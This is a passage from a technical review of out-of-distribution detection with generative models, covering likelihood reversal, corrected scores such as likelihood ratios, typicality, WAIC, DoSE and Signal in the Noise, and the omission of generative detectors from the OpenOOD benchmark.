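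To test the role of entropy, the researchers added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, which is less than three of the 256 brightness levels. This fits the equation, but it doesn't show that the model had got better at recognising house numbers, because the alteration tests showed that CIFAR-10's own images are also flagged by likelihood when noise is added.

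The equation doesn't explain why the model fits SVHN as well as it does. If p_θ were close to zero on house numbers, KL(Q ‖ p_θ) would be large enough to prevent the reversal, whatever the entropies. The entropy explanation is therefore compatible with estimation error. Another experiment in the same paper shows that entropy alone isn't a sufficient explanation. When the OOD inputs were pure Gaussian noise of increasing strength, a model trained on CelebA detected them at about the same low noise level as a model trained on SVHN. CelebA's entropy is closer to CIFAR-10's, so we would expect a different pattern if entropy were the only factor.

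### The choice of coordinates

Changing the data's coordinates can change which inputs have the higher density. A flow shows this directly because it represents each image both as pixels and as noise. Nalisnick and colleagues computed the two terms of Glow's log-likelihood separately. SVHN images had slightly lower density than CIFAR-10 images in the noise coordinates, which is the right order. The log-determinant, which converts the noise density into a density over pixels, was much higher for SVHN and reversed the order.

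Dropping the log-determinant would not solve the problem. SVHN still got the higher likelihood from a version of Glow trained with a log-determinant that is the same for every image. In that model, the reversal also appears in the noise coordinates.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that a point with zero density has zero density in every coordinate system, so the choice of coordinates shouldn't matter if ID and OOD data don't overlap. This is correct for a perfect model, but a flow with Gaussian noise gives every image some positive density, so its rankings do depend on the coordinates.

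As Li and colleagues point out, p(x) alone depends on the choice of coordinates. The ratio of OOD density to ID density does not, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels.

### Why density alone is not enough

The ratio is also the best possible score. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, flagging the inputs with the highest

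r(x) = p(x|OOD) / p(x|ID)

catches at least as many OOD inputs as any other rule with the same rate of false alarms. This holds at every rate, so no other score has a higher AUROC. Low ID density does equally well only if it puts the inputs in the same order as r(x).

The earlier result that low density is the optimal criterion when OOD data is uniformly distributed is a special case of this lemma. The proof by Järve and colleagues builds on Christopher Bishop's 1994 result that thresholding the density is the right decision rule under the same assumption.

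Low density can also be the best score when the OOD data are not uniform. Suppose the ID data follow N(0, 1) and the OOD data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. The ratio of OOD to ID density rises with distance from zero, so low ID density is the best score, with an AUROC of 0.705. If the OOD standard deviation is 0.5 instead, the ratio falls with distance, and flagging low density gives the worst possible order, with an AUROC of 0.295. The ID model is perfect in both cases, so choosing which way to rank requires an assumption about the OOD data.

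Li and colleagues' example, with ID data from N(0, 1) and OOD data from N(2, 1), shows a milder failure. Here r(x) = exp(2x − 2).

| x | ID density | Ratio r(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 7.39 |

The values −2 and 2 are equally unusual for ID data, so they get the same density score. The ratio shows that 2 probably came from the OOD distribution and −2 almost certainly didn't. Ranking by low density gives an AUROC of about 0.855, and ranking by the ratio gives about 0.921. The ratio's remaining errors are unavoidable because the two distributions overlap.

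Zhang and Wischik therefore distinguish outlier detection from OOD detection. Low p(x) is a reasonable sign that an input is unusual for the ID distribution, but inputs from another distribution may not be unusual in that sense. They also show that confidence scores can be written as a ratio of p(x|ID) to p(x|OOD). For example, ranking inputs by H(y|x), the entropy of the classifier's label probabilities, is optimal when p(x|OOD) is proportional to exp(H(y|x)) × p(x|ID). This describes OOD inputs that resemble the ID data except that ambiguous ones are more common. So the classifier-based score also depends on an implicit assumption about OOD data.

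Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove, under mild conditions, that for every score there is some OOD distribution on which it does no better than chance, even with a perfect ID model. Likelihood fails this way when the ID distribution is a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and each OOD sample is an ID sample moved onto the diagonal line, at the same distance from the centre. ID samples almost never fall exactly on that line, so the two distributions are easy to tell apart. But moving a point this way doesn't change its density under the ID distribution, so likelihood has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

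Researchers have to choose a substitute for p(x|OOD), and many corrections to the raw likelihood amount to such a choice. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) reports very low AUROCs for likelihood on text and recommends a likelihood ratio that uses a general language model as the substitute. However, plain likelihood did better than the ratio on some spam datasets. Spammers often misspell words deliberately, so a model of ordinary language describes their messages poorly.

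### When a better fit does not improve detection

More accurate generative models won't necessarily fix the problem, because a less accurate model can be a better detector. In the N(2, 1) example, suppose we model the ID data as N(−1, 1) instead of N(0, 1). The average log-likelihood on ID data falls by 0.5 nats, but the AUROC rises from 0.855 to 0.919 because the OOD values are now farther from the model's peak. Li and colleagues note that moving the mean ever farther to the left brings the AUROC to its maximum while making the fit arbitrarily bad. The error improves detection only because it moves the model's mean away from the OOD data. If the OOD data came from N(−2, 1), the same model would have an AUROC of 0.5.

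Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath found a similar effect in images, in a test where they knew the true density. They treated a trained Glow model as the true ID distribution, drew 40,000 images from it and trained a second Glow on them for 50 epochs. The second model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the true density, but it was better at detecting CelebA images as OOD, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96.

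Li and colleagues tested the relationship between fit and detection in three kinds of model:

- **Gaussian mixtures.** They fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of an ImageNet classifier, then moved the covariance step by step from its estimated value towards the identity matrix. The fit to ID data got worse at each step, while OOD detection got better.
- **Real NVP.** They trained flows of different sizes on CelebA and tested them on CIFAR-10. The flows with higher likelihoods on CelebA weren't consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10.
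- **Diffusion Transformer.** They used the training loss of this modern image generator as an OOD score, and it failed badly.

The Real NVP result is the most direct evidence about likelihoods computed from images, but it covers only one architecture and one pair of datasets. The Gaussian mixtures were fitted to a classifier's features, so that result may partly reflect which feature directions the covariance emphasises. The Diffusion Transformer test used the error in predicting noise, which isn't the same as the likelihood from the probability-flow equation. These experiments and the theory make it unwise to choose a detector by how well it fits the ID data. Other scores computed from the same models may still work, since a flow provides the noise vector and the log-determinant separately, while the raw likelihood combines them into a single sum.

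## Generative scores that correct or replace the raw likelihood

Researchers have proposed many generative scores as alternatives to raw likelihood, mostly in response to the reversal on SVHN. A bad result for raw likelihood therefore doesn't show that the other scores also perform badly. Some of them require a second model, a file compressor or several trained copies of the model, while others require only ID data.

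### Likelihood ratios

The best possible score is the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x|ID), so one way to correct the likelihood is to supply a stand-in for the unknown numerator. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a "background" model p₀ on corrupted ID inputs and used the score

S(x) = log p₀(x) − log p(x).

The method corrupts an input by replacing each pixel or letter with a random different one with probability μ, usually between 0.1 and 0.2. This destroys much of what is specific to the training data but keeps general properties, such as how much of an image is plain background. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

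As an invented example, suppose a clothing image has a log-likelihood of −2,000 under the main model and −2,300 under the background model, while a handwritten digit has −1,000 and −1,010. Raw likelihood makes the digit look far more familiar. Subtracting the main model's log-likelihood from the background model's gives scores of −300 for the clothing and −10 for the digit, which correctly ranks the clothing as more familiar.

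For a PixelCNN++ model trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994. The main model's likelihood mostly followed the share of black pixels, with a correlation of 0.85. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.930.

Ren and colleagues also tested the ratio on a harder problem, short DNA sequences from bacteria. The ID data came from ten classes discovered before 2011, and the OOD data came from classes discovered after 2016. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, while the best classifier-based score they tested reached 0.697.

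The method needs a second trained model, the background model, and a choice of μ. The background model trains on altered ID data, so Bomatter and colleagues' objection that such models require OOD data for training doesn't quite apply. But Ren and colleagues did use OOD data for tuning, with greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images for the SVHN test. The ratio also doesn't work well with every generative model. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN was only 0.265.

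### Correcting for compressed size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, used a file compressor instead of a background model. Their score is

S(x) = −(1/D) log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where D is the number of dimensions and L(x) is the size of the losslessly compressed image in bits per dimension. A compressor that stores an image in b bits acts like a model that gives it probability 2^(−b), so this is another likelihood ratio. A positive score means that a general-purpose compressor describes the image more briefly than the model trained on ID data does.

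The correction follows from an experiment in which Serrà and colleagues averaged the pixels of noise images over larger and larger blocks, making the images simpler without adding content. The likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose as the blocks grew. Across their datasets, log-likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 correlated with compressed size at −0.90 or stronger.

The correction with the FLIF compressor raised Glow's AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. However, the results for Glow also show that the choice of compressor matters a great deal.

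| Compressor | CIFAR-10 as ID, SVHN as OOD | Fashion-MNIST as ID, MNIST as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| PNG | 0.787 | 0.841 |
| JPEG2000 | 0.974 | 0.493 |
| FLIF | 0.950 | 0.997 |

JPEG2000 performs best on the first pair but no better than chance on the second. FLIF does well on both, and it usually produced the smallest files, which a practitioner can check without OOD data.

Serrà and colleagues also report that a larger Glow model improves the score, with the AUROC on SVHN rising from 0.783 to 0.950 when PNG is the compressor. The 0.950 seems to be a mislabelled FLIF result, because the column for the largest model matches their FLIF results on every dataset and their separate PNG result for that model is 0.787. The apparent gain from model size therefore probably comes from FLIF being the better compressor.

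Bomatter and colleagues reran the correction with PNG and a flow-matching model. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN they got an AUROC of 0.782, close to the earlier PNG result. For a model trained on CelebA, the correction made detection worse than raw likelihood, lowering the AUROC from 0.728 to 0.224 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.179 to 0.077 on SVHN. The last figure means that the flow usually saved more bits relative to PNG on house numbers than on the faces it was trained on. PNG was evidently a poor stand-in for the density of OOD images, and some kinds of data have no suitable compressor.

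*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applied the idea to diffusion models. In these models, image complexity mainly affects the low-noise terms of the likelihood bound.

### Typicality

If SVHN images have suspiciously high likelihoods, a detector can flag high values as well as low ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed the score

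S(x) = |−log p(x) − H|,

where H is the entropy of the model. They estimated H by averaging −log p(x) over the training data, which worked markedly better than averaging over the model's own samples. To set the threshold, they repeatedly drew groups of images from held-out ID data and recorded how far each group's average strayed from H. The test therefore needs no OOD data and no second model.

The test is designed for batches of inputs that are either all ID or all OOD. Suppose −log p(x) has a standard deviation of 1,000 nats in both datasets, and the OOD average is 500 nats lower. The scores of single images then overlap heavily. The average over 100 images has a standard deviation of 100 nats, so the same gap is five standard deviations wide. A hospital could use such a test to check a week of scans from a new machine, but it helps less with a single patient.

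For single images, Bomatter and colleagues found that the typicality test raised the AUROC of their CIFAR-10 model on SVHN from 0.105 to 0.790 but lowered it on CelebA from 0.496 to 0.421. CIFAR-10 contains both very plain and very detailed photographs, so its likelihoods are widely spread. The likelihoods of CelebA faces are closer to the CIFAR-10 average than those of many CIFAR-10 images, so the test scores the faces as more typical. Nalisnick and colleagues had already pointed out that their test can't detect an OOD distribution whose typical set lies inside the model's.

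### Ensembles and refitting

Another approach looks for signs that the likelihood itself is unreliable. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained five models from different random starting points and computed the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion,

WAIC(x) = mean[log p(x)] − variance[log p(x)],

with both taken over the five models. A low value marks the input as OOD. The reasoning is that the models should agree where the training data constrained them and disagree elsewhere.

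Suppose the models give an ID image an average log-likelihood of −7,400 with a variance of 100, and an OOD image −5,100 with a variance of 5,000. The WAIC values are −7,500 and −10,100, so subtracting the variance correctly ranks the ID image higher. But this ranking depends on the units, because dividing the log-likelihoods by a constant c divides their mean by c and their variance by c². In bits per dimension, the variances nearly vanish and the OOD image scores higher again.

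In "WAIC, but Why?", Choi and colleagues fitted an ensemble of Gaussians to Gaussian data and found that WAIC, like likelihood, was highest at the centre, where samples almost never fall. WAIC should therefore fail to detect SVHN images if they lie in such a region. But it detected them well, because the likelihoods from their Glow models varied more across the ensemble for SVHN than for CIFAR-10.

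Later work didn't find this consistently. Bomatter and colleagues trained five flow-matching models and got an AUROC of only 0.332 on SVHN, because the variances for CIFAR-10 and SVHN largely overlapped. They suspect that flow matching gives more stable likelihoods than Glow. If so, better training removes the signal that WAIC uses. Ren and colleagues also used five models and got only 0.221 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. The ensemble also takes a lot of computing, about 400 extra hours in Bomatter and colleagues' experiments.

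Xiao and colleagues refit part of a single model instead. Their score, likelihood regret, applies to variational autoencoders. The detector keeps the decoder fixed, adjusts the encoder's distribution over the hidden variables to suit the one input it is scoring, and measures how much the lower bound improves:

S(x) = L(x; best encoder distribution for x) − L(x; trained encoder).

An ID image should gain little from the refit, since training already fitted the encoder to similar images. Refitting must be limited to the encoder, because refitting the whole network would let it reproduce almost any image. Regret therefore measures how much of the gap between the bound and log p(x) came from the encoder's poor approximation of the posterior. It doesn't correct the likelihood itself, because log p(x) depends only on the decoder and the prior, which stay fixed.

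Likelihood regret raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.193 to 0.875 for an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10. It reached only 0.714 on CelebA and 0.691 on LSUN, although these were the best results on either dataset among the scores that Xiao and colleagues tried. Computing likelihood regret requires a separate optimisation for every input.

### Repairs that cost something elsewhere

Most of these methods were a response to the same few dataset pairs, so good results on those pairs are weak evidence that the methods work generally. In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested several of them on variational autoencoders and included pairs where raw likelihood already did well. The table gives AUROCs, with the ID dataset named first.

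| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.249 | 0.077 | 0.278 | 0.999 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.298 | 0.246 | 0.678 | 0.979 |
| Likelihood regret | 0.855 | 0.349 | 0.705 | 0.948 |
| Complexity correction (PNG) | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.759 | 0.993 |
| WAIC | 0.943 | 0.659 | 0.455 | 0.969 |
| *Resultant* | 0.945 | 0.883 | 0.756 | 0.999 |

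The losses in the last column are small, but the instability in the other columns is more worrying. Likelihood regret detects SVHN well when the ID data are CIFAR-10 but not when they are CIFAR-100, even though the two CIFAR datasets contain very similar photographs. With CelebA as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the complexity correction reached 0.759, compared with 0.224 for Bomatter and colleagues' flow. A correction's performance on one generative model may be a poor guide to its performance on another.

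*Resultant* replaces the autoencoder's standard Gaussian prior with a distribution fitted to the hidden variables of the training images, and it adds a term for complexity. That term is highest when an image's complexity matches a reference level derived from the ID data, and it falls when the image is simpler or more complex. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that the term can't make detection worse on average, but that holds only if ID images are, on average, closer to the reference level than OOD images are. The term would fail on OOD images that clustered around that level, much as the typicality test fails on CelebA's faces.

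### Several statistics at once

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of the noise's log-density and the log-determinant, and both terms can be unusual even when the sum is ordinary. For a CIFAR-10 flow at 3.49 bits per dimension, the first term averages about −4,360 nats under Gaussian noise, which leaves −3,070 for the second. An image with terms of −5,000 and −2,430 has the same total, so neither raw likelihood nor a typicality test would flag it.

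Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a detector, DoSE, that examines the parts separately. It works as follows:

1. Train a generative model on ID data.
2. Compute several statistics T₁, T₂, … for every training image. For a flow, these are the log-likelihood, the noise's log-density and the log-determinant.
3. Fit a one-dimensional density q_j to the training values of each statistic, by placing a small bell curve on every value and averaging the curves.
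4. Score a new image by S(x) = −Σ_j log q_j(T_j(x)).

The score is high when any statistic has a value that was rare in training, whether too high or too low. Adding the logarithms treats the statistics as independent, but they aren't here, since one is the sum of the other two. Morningstar and colleagues also offer a version that models the statistics jointly with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training values.

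DoSE needs no labels, OOD data or retraining, but someone has to choose the statistics. Morningstar and colleagues tried to rank them by a theoretical bound but could not separate several of them, which is partly why they used them all. For variational autoencoders, *Inference, Fast and Slow* chooses the quantities from which the model computes its likelihood, on the grounds that too few statistics lose information and too many make their density hard to estimate.

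### Signal in the Noise

Signal in the Noise, by Bomatter and colleagues, does not use the likelihood. The method, which also supplied the noise score in the EEG experiments described earlier, uses a continuous flow trained by flow matching to convert each image x to its noise vector z. For an ID image, the 3,072 coordinates of z should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so one image provides a large sample for a statistical test.

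The Gaussian log-density of z can't show whether z looks like random noise, because it depends only on z's length. A vector whose coordinates all equal 1 has the squared length expected of Gaussian noise, 3,072, but it doesn't look like random draws. The method therefore uses two other tests.

The first is the Anderson-Darling statistic, which compares the distribution of the coordinates with the normal curve. With the coordinates sorted so that z₍₁₎ is the smallest, it is

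A = −D − Σ_i [(2i − 1)/D] × [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. For the three coordinates −1, 0 and 1, A is 0.19. For 1, 1 and 1, it is 3.04. The statistic rises if the coordinates have the wrong mean, the wrong spread or the wrong shape.

Sorting draws from a normal distribution into ascending order wouldn't change A, although the result would be far from random. The second test checks for such patterns. It computes the power spectrum of z, which shows how strongly the vector varies at each frequency, and divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean. This ratio is about 1 for independent Gaussian noise and higher for a regular pattern, which concentrates the power in a few frequencies. If all the power were at one of 3,072 frequencies, the ratio would be √3071, or about 55. The test detects only correlation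 between coordinates, so it can miss other kinds of dependence.

The two statistics have different scales, so the method converts each to a quantile, the share of held-out ID images with an equal or lower value. The score is the larger of the two quantiles.

### Controlling false alarms

A threshold of 0.95 would flag more than 5% of ID images, because each image has two chances to look unusual. If the tests were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of them. Bomatter and colleagues therefore use half of the held-out ID data to compute the quantiles for each test and the other half to estimate the distribution of the larger quantile. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector flags an image if its score falls in the top 5% of scores from the second half.

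This works without OOD data because a new ID image is equally likely to take any rank among the held-out ones, so it lands in the top 5% about 5% of the time. That rate holds even if the flow is inaccurate, because its errors affect the held-out images and the new ID image in the same way. The errors do make the detector miss more OOD images, though.

With n held-out images, Bomatter and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is at most

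α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where α is the target rate. The bound is loose. For 5,000 images, a target of 5% and δ = 0.05, it allows a rate of nearly 20%. The measured rate on CIFAR-10 test images stayed close to the target. The guarantee isn't a reason to prefer this detector over others, though, because the same calibration on held-out ID scores works for raw likelihood or for a classifier's MSP.

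### How well it detects unfamiliar images

Bomatter and colleagues compared the scores on flow-matching models trained on three datasets. The table gives AUROCs. All scores in a row use the same model, except WAIC, which requires an ensemble.

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | Raw likelihood | Complexity (PNG) | WAIC | Typicality | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
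| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

Signal in the Noise had the highest AUROC on five of the six dataset pairs and was within 0.003 of the best on the other. It removed the reversal on SVHN and still did well on the pairs that raw likelihood handled well. Its weakest result, 0.671 for CelebA faces against CIFAR-10, is still poor because it means that an in-distribution image and an OOD image are ranked in the wrong order about a third of the time.

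The improvement over DoSE comes mainly from the choice of statistics. When Bomatter and colleagues combined their two noise tests as DoSE does, by fitting densities to them, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.915, much closer to their own method's 0.946 than to DoSE's 0.802.

Signal in the Noise was also tested on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 images altered in 19 ways on which likelihood gave such uneven results. The average AUROC was 0.85 for Signal in the Noise, 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for raw likelihood. Signal in the Noise detected JPEG compression with an AUROC of 0.97, while typicality scored 0.44. Its lowest results were 0.64 for fog and 0.60 for changed contrast, on which DoSE scored 0.70. The two noise tests complement each other because the Anderson-Darling statistic is more sensitive to brightness and the power spectrum is more sensitive to motion blur.

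These altered images are covariate shifts, which not every user wants flagged. The experiments don't include a near-OOD test such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where the new classes appear in the same kind of photograph.

The images with the most extreme scores matter most to a system that can tolerate few false alarms. Among the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images, the 150 that raw likelihood ranked as most unfamiliar all came from CIFAR-10. Typicality and DoSE also ranked mostly CIFAR-10 images at the top, many of them very simple. The top 150 for Signal in the Noise were mostly SVHN images.

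The method fails on some CIFAR-10 photographs with large areas of constant background. The flow doesn't fully turn these areas into Gaussian noise, so they remain visible in z, and the Anderson-Darling statistic wrongly flags the image as OOD. Bomatter and colleagues think the network architecture, a U-Net, is partly responsible. Glow had a related problem in Choi and colleagues' experiments. Gaussian noise with 3,072 dimensions should lie about 55.4 units from the centre, but Glow mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to shells with average radii between 42 and 54. Real flows only approximately turn ID images into Gaussian noise, and a better flow might improve the detector.

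### Scores from the path and from inside the model

DiffPath, which Heng, Thiery and Soh proposed in 2024, is based on the opposite assumption, that a diffusion model turns even OOD images into something close to Gaussian noise. It therefore ignores the endpoint and measures how quickly the path from image to noise changes and how much it curves. One advantage is that a single diffusion model can serve for different ID datasets. However, its result on CIFAR-10 against CelebA depended on how the experimenters resized the images.

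*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) also uses the path, but to identify what kind of shift has occurred. The kind matters because a corrupted image might need cleaning, while a new class might call for retraining. The paper's method, DISC, denoises an image with a diffusion model and measures at many steps how the result differs from the original. One measure compares the structure of the two images, and another gauges their perceptual similarity. The detector keeps all these measurements instead of reducing them to one number.

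They support this with a proof that, for almost any single score, two different OOD distributions can have exactly the same distribution of scores as the ID data. The proof shifts probability between inputs that share a score, which leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. The same method works for a list of scores whenever different inputs share the same list, so the limit also applies to combinations of scores. The case for DISC therefore rests on its experiments, in which single scores separated most kinds of OOD image from CIFAR-10 but gave similar values to different kinds.

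Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) use many likelihoods from one model in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution from sums and products of simpler ones, so each node has its own likelihood for some subset of the variables. The detector averages each node's likelihood over a batch of inputs and measures the distance between these averages and the ones the circuit implies. Nodes with large differences show which variables have shifted.

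The circuit's structure allows the expected averages and an approximate threshold to be calculated accurately enough that the test needs no held-out ID data. However, the test treats the fitted model as the ID distribution, so if the fit is imperfect, it will reject ID data too when the batch is large enough. Signal in the Noise calibrates on real ID images, so errors in the flow don't raise its false-alarm rate. The circuit test so far covers only discrete variables, and its experiments used tabular data and MNIST.

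## Why standard benchmarks leave generative detectors out

OpenOOD is one of the most widely used benchmarks for OOD detection on images. Its two versions cover dozens of methods, but none of them computes an image's likelihood under a normalising flow, a variational autoencoder or a diffusion model. Zhang and colleagues gave reasons for this omission in version 1.5, but Yang and colleagues gave none for the first version, so any reason we attribute to them is an inference.

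### The methods in OpenOOD

In the first version, Yang and colleagues ran 35 methods on nine benchmarks. Four methods came from anomaly detection, which looks for defects and other oddities in one kind of data. Three came from open-set recognition, where researchers train a classifier on some classes of a dataset and test it on the rest. OOD detection contributed 22, and the other six came from work on model uncertainty and data augmentation. The only rule they stated for choosing methods was a preference for open-source code.

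Zhang and colleagues cover 40 methods in version 1.5: 20 post-hoc scores, 10 ways of training the classifier, 4 that also train on outliers, and 6 kinds of data augmentation. They gave priority to work from leading conferences and journals with public code, because such work is easier to adapt reliably. The preference for leading venues can't explain the omission of generative methods, because one of the four generative papers they name as missing, by Kirichenko and colleagues, appeared at NeurIPS, which is on their list.

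The table gives AUROCs for some of the methods in version 1.5, averaged over the datasets in each group. MDS is the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues, and LogitNorm is a way of training the classifier.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy score | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
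| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| MDS | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| RMDS | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| LogitNorm | 0.923 | 0.967 | 0.746 | 0.915 |
| OpenGAN | 0.537 | 0.546 | Not tested | Not tested |

No method leads everywhere. ASH has the highest AUROCs in the table on ImageNet-1K but does worse than MSP, the simplest score, on CIFAR-10.

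Some of these methods have a generative component, but it models a classifier's features instead of images. MDS fits a Gaussian to each class. RMDS also fits a single Gaussian to all the classes and uses it as a background score, as Ren and colleagues used a background model to correct the likelihood of images. On near-OOD ImageNet, this correction raised the AUROC from 0.554 to 0.770. A feature density can therefore look useless or competitive depending on the correction, which is a reason not to judge image densities by raw likelihood alone.

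OpenGAN trains one network to generate fake features and another, the discriminator, to tell them from real ones. Its OOD score is the discriminator's output, which isn't a likelihood, so OpenGAN's AUROC of 0.537 is not evidence about flows or diffusion models.

The omission has continued since version 1.5. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues' code repository listed more than 60 methods. Its OOD detection section included SEM, another feature density method, but no likelihood from a flow, autoencoder or diffusion model. OpenOOD's leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), describes all six of its leaderboards as benchmarks for image classification.

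The first version included some detectors that need no labels. One of them, DRAEM, reconstructs an image and uses a second network to compare the result with the original. With CIFAR-100 as ID, its AUROC on the far-OOD sets was 0.854, above the best post-hoc score's 0.824. On the near-OOD sets it reached only 0.727, below the best post-hoc score's 0.810. None of the four anomaly-detection methods is among the 40 methods in version 1.5.

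### A detector on top of a classifier

Zhang and colleagues define both OOD data and the formal goal of a detector solely in terms of probability distributions. The goal is to minimise the "open space risk", the share of accepted inputs that are OOD when ID and OOD inputs are equally common. If a detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs, the risk is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.95), or about 17%. Neither the definition nor the goal requires a classifier, so a flow could be assessed in the same way.

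Zhang and colleagues introduce a classifier, f, when they turn to images. They say a detector is needed "on top of" f and write its score as S(x; f). A likelihood fits this formula as a score that ignores f, but the OpenOOD software is designed to work with a classifier. In the example on its page, the user loads a trained ImageNet classifier and chooses a post-hoc score by name.

Zhang and colleagues also report each method's accuracy at labelling ID images. This is a sensible check on methods that retrain the classifier, because retraining might improve detection but cause more labelling errors. A post-hoc score can't change the accuracy, so all 20 post-hoc methods have the same figure on CIFAR-10, 95.06%. A flow used alongside that classifier would have the same accuracy.

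Version 1.5 also has a "full-spectrum" test, which counts an image as ID if it still shows a known class, even when its appearance has changed. For ImageNet, the test adds corrupted images (with noise or blur, for example), artistic renderings such as drawings, and newly collected photographs of the same classes.

Most detectors lose more than 10 percentage points of AUROC on near-OOD sets in this test. MSP falls from 0.760 to 0.608. AUROC is an average over ID images, and the added images make up roughly 50,000 of the 95,000, so MSP's AUROC on the added images alone works out to about 0.47. MSP therefore scores familiar classes with a changed appearance as slightly more likely to be OOD than new classes.

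Many generative detectors would probably do badly here too. Signal in the Noise, for example, was fairly good at detecting altered CIFAR-10 images, which would lower its score on the full-spectrum test. But Zhang and colleagues included classifier-based detectors even though they also struggle.

PyTorch-OOD, another evaluation library, applies the opposite rule and favours detectors that flag altered images of known classes. Zhang and colleagues criticise it for this, but a hospital might want those images flagged when a scanner's output changes.

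### No classifier to attach to

Zhang and colleagues give scope as their main reason for leaving out generative detectors. They assume that the user already has a classifier, so they consider only discriminative detectors. They add that, to their knowledge, generative methods had not been shown to scale to ImageNet, and that these methods were generally less competitive and often needed special architectures and training that would take extra work to integrate.

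The scope suits someone who has a classifier and wants to add a detector that needs little compute, but they could also run a generative detector beside the classifier. In their survey, Yang and colleagues note that density-based methods are an exception to the rule that OOD detection requires ID classification. A missing accuracy figure also didn't prevent a method from being included in OpenOOD. The first version ran its anomaly-detection methods by treating all ID images as one group and left their accuracy blank. Version 1.5 also leaves accuracy blank for CIDER and NPOS, which train a network without the usual final layer.

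Zhang and colleagues also tried post-hoc scores on a model that estimates age from photographs of faces. The OOD images were patterns from Textures and scenes from Places365, which are obviously not faces.

| Score | AUROC on Textures | AUROC on Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.584 | 0.397 |
| Maximum logit | 0.596 | 0.415 |
| Energy score | 0.453 | 0.637 |

At least one score beat chance by about 10 points on each dataset, which they took as evidence that the framework extends to other tasks. But none of the three scores beat chance on both datasets, so a practitioner wouldn't know which to choose. The scores were available only because this model assigns softmax probabilities to ages from 0 to 100. A generative model of faces would not depend on the form of the age model's output, so it would have been a useful comparison.

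### Poor past results

Yang and colleagues were less negative about density-based methods in the first OpenOOD paper than in their survey. In the OpenOOD paper, they wrote that such methods "also achieve good performance" and are easier to analyse theoretically. They cited three methods based on autoencoders but included none of them in the comparison. In the survey, they concluded that generative models can be very hard to train and that their performance "can often lag behind" that of classification-based approaches. Both statements can be true, since a method can perform well without being the best. Several researchers worked on both of these papers and on the version 1.5 paper, so the reasons given for version 1.5 are not independent of these earlier views.

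Benchmark designers had reason to be cautious about likelihood methods. Ding, Aleksandraus and colleagues (2025) say in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that researchers mostly moved to post-hoc methods because of problems with likelihood, such as models assigning higher likelihood to SVHN images than to in-distribution images.

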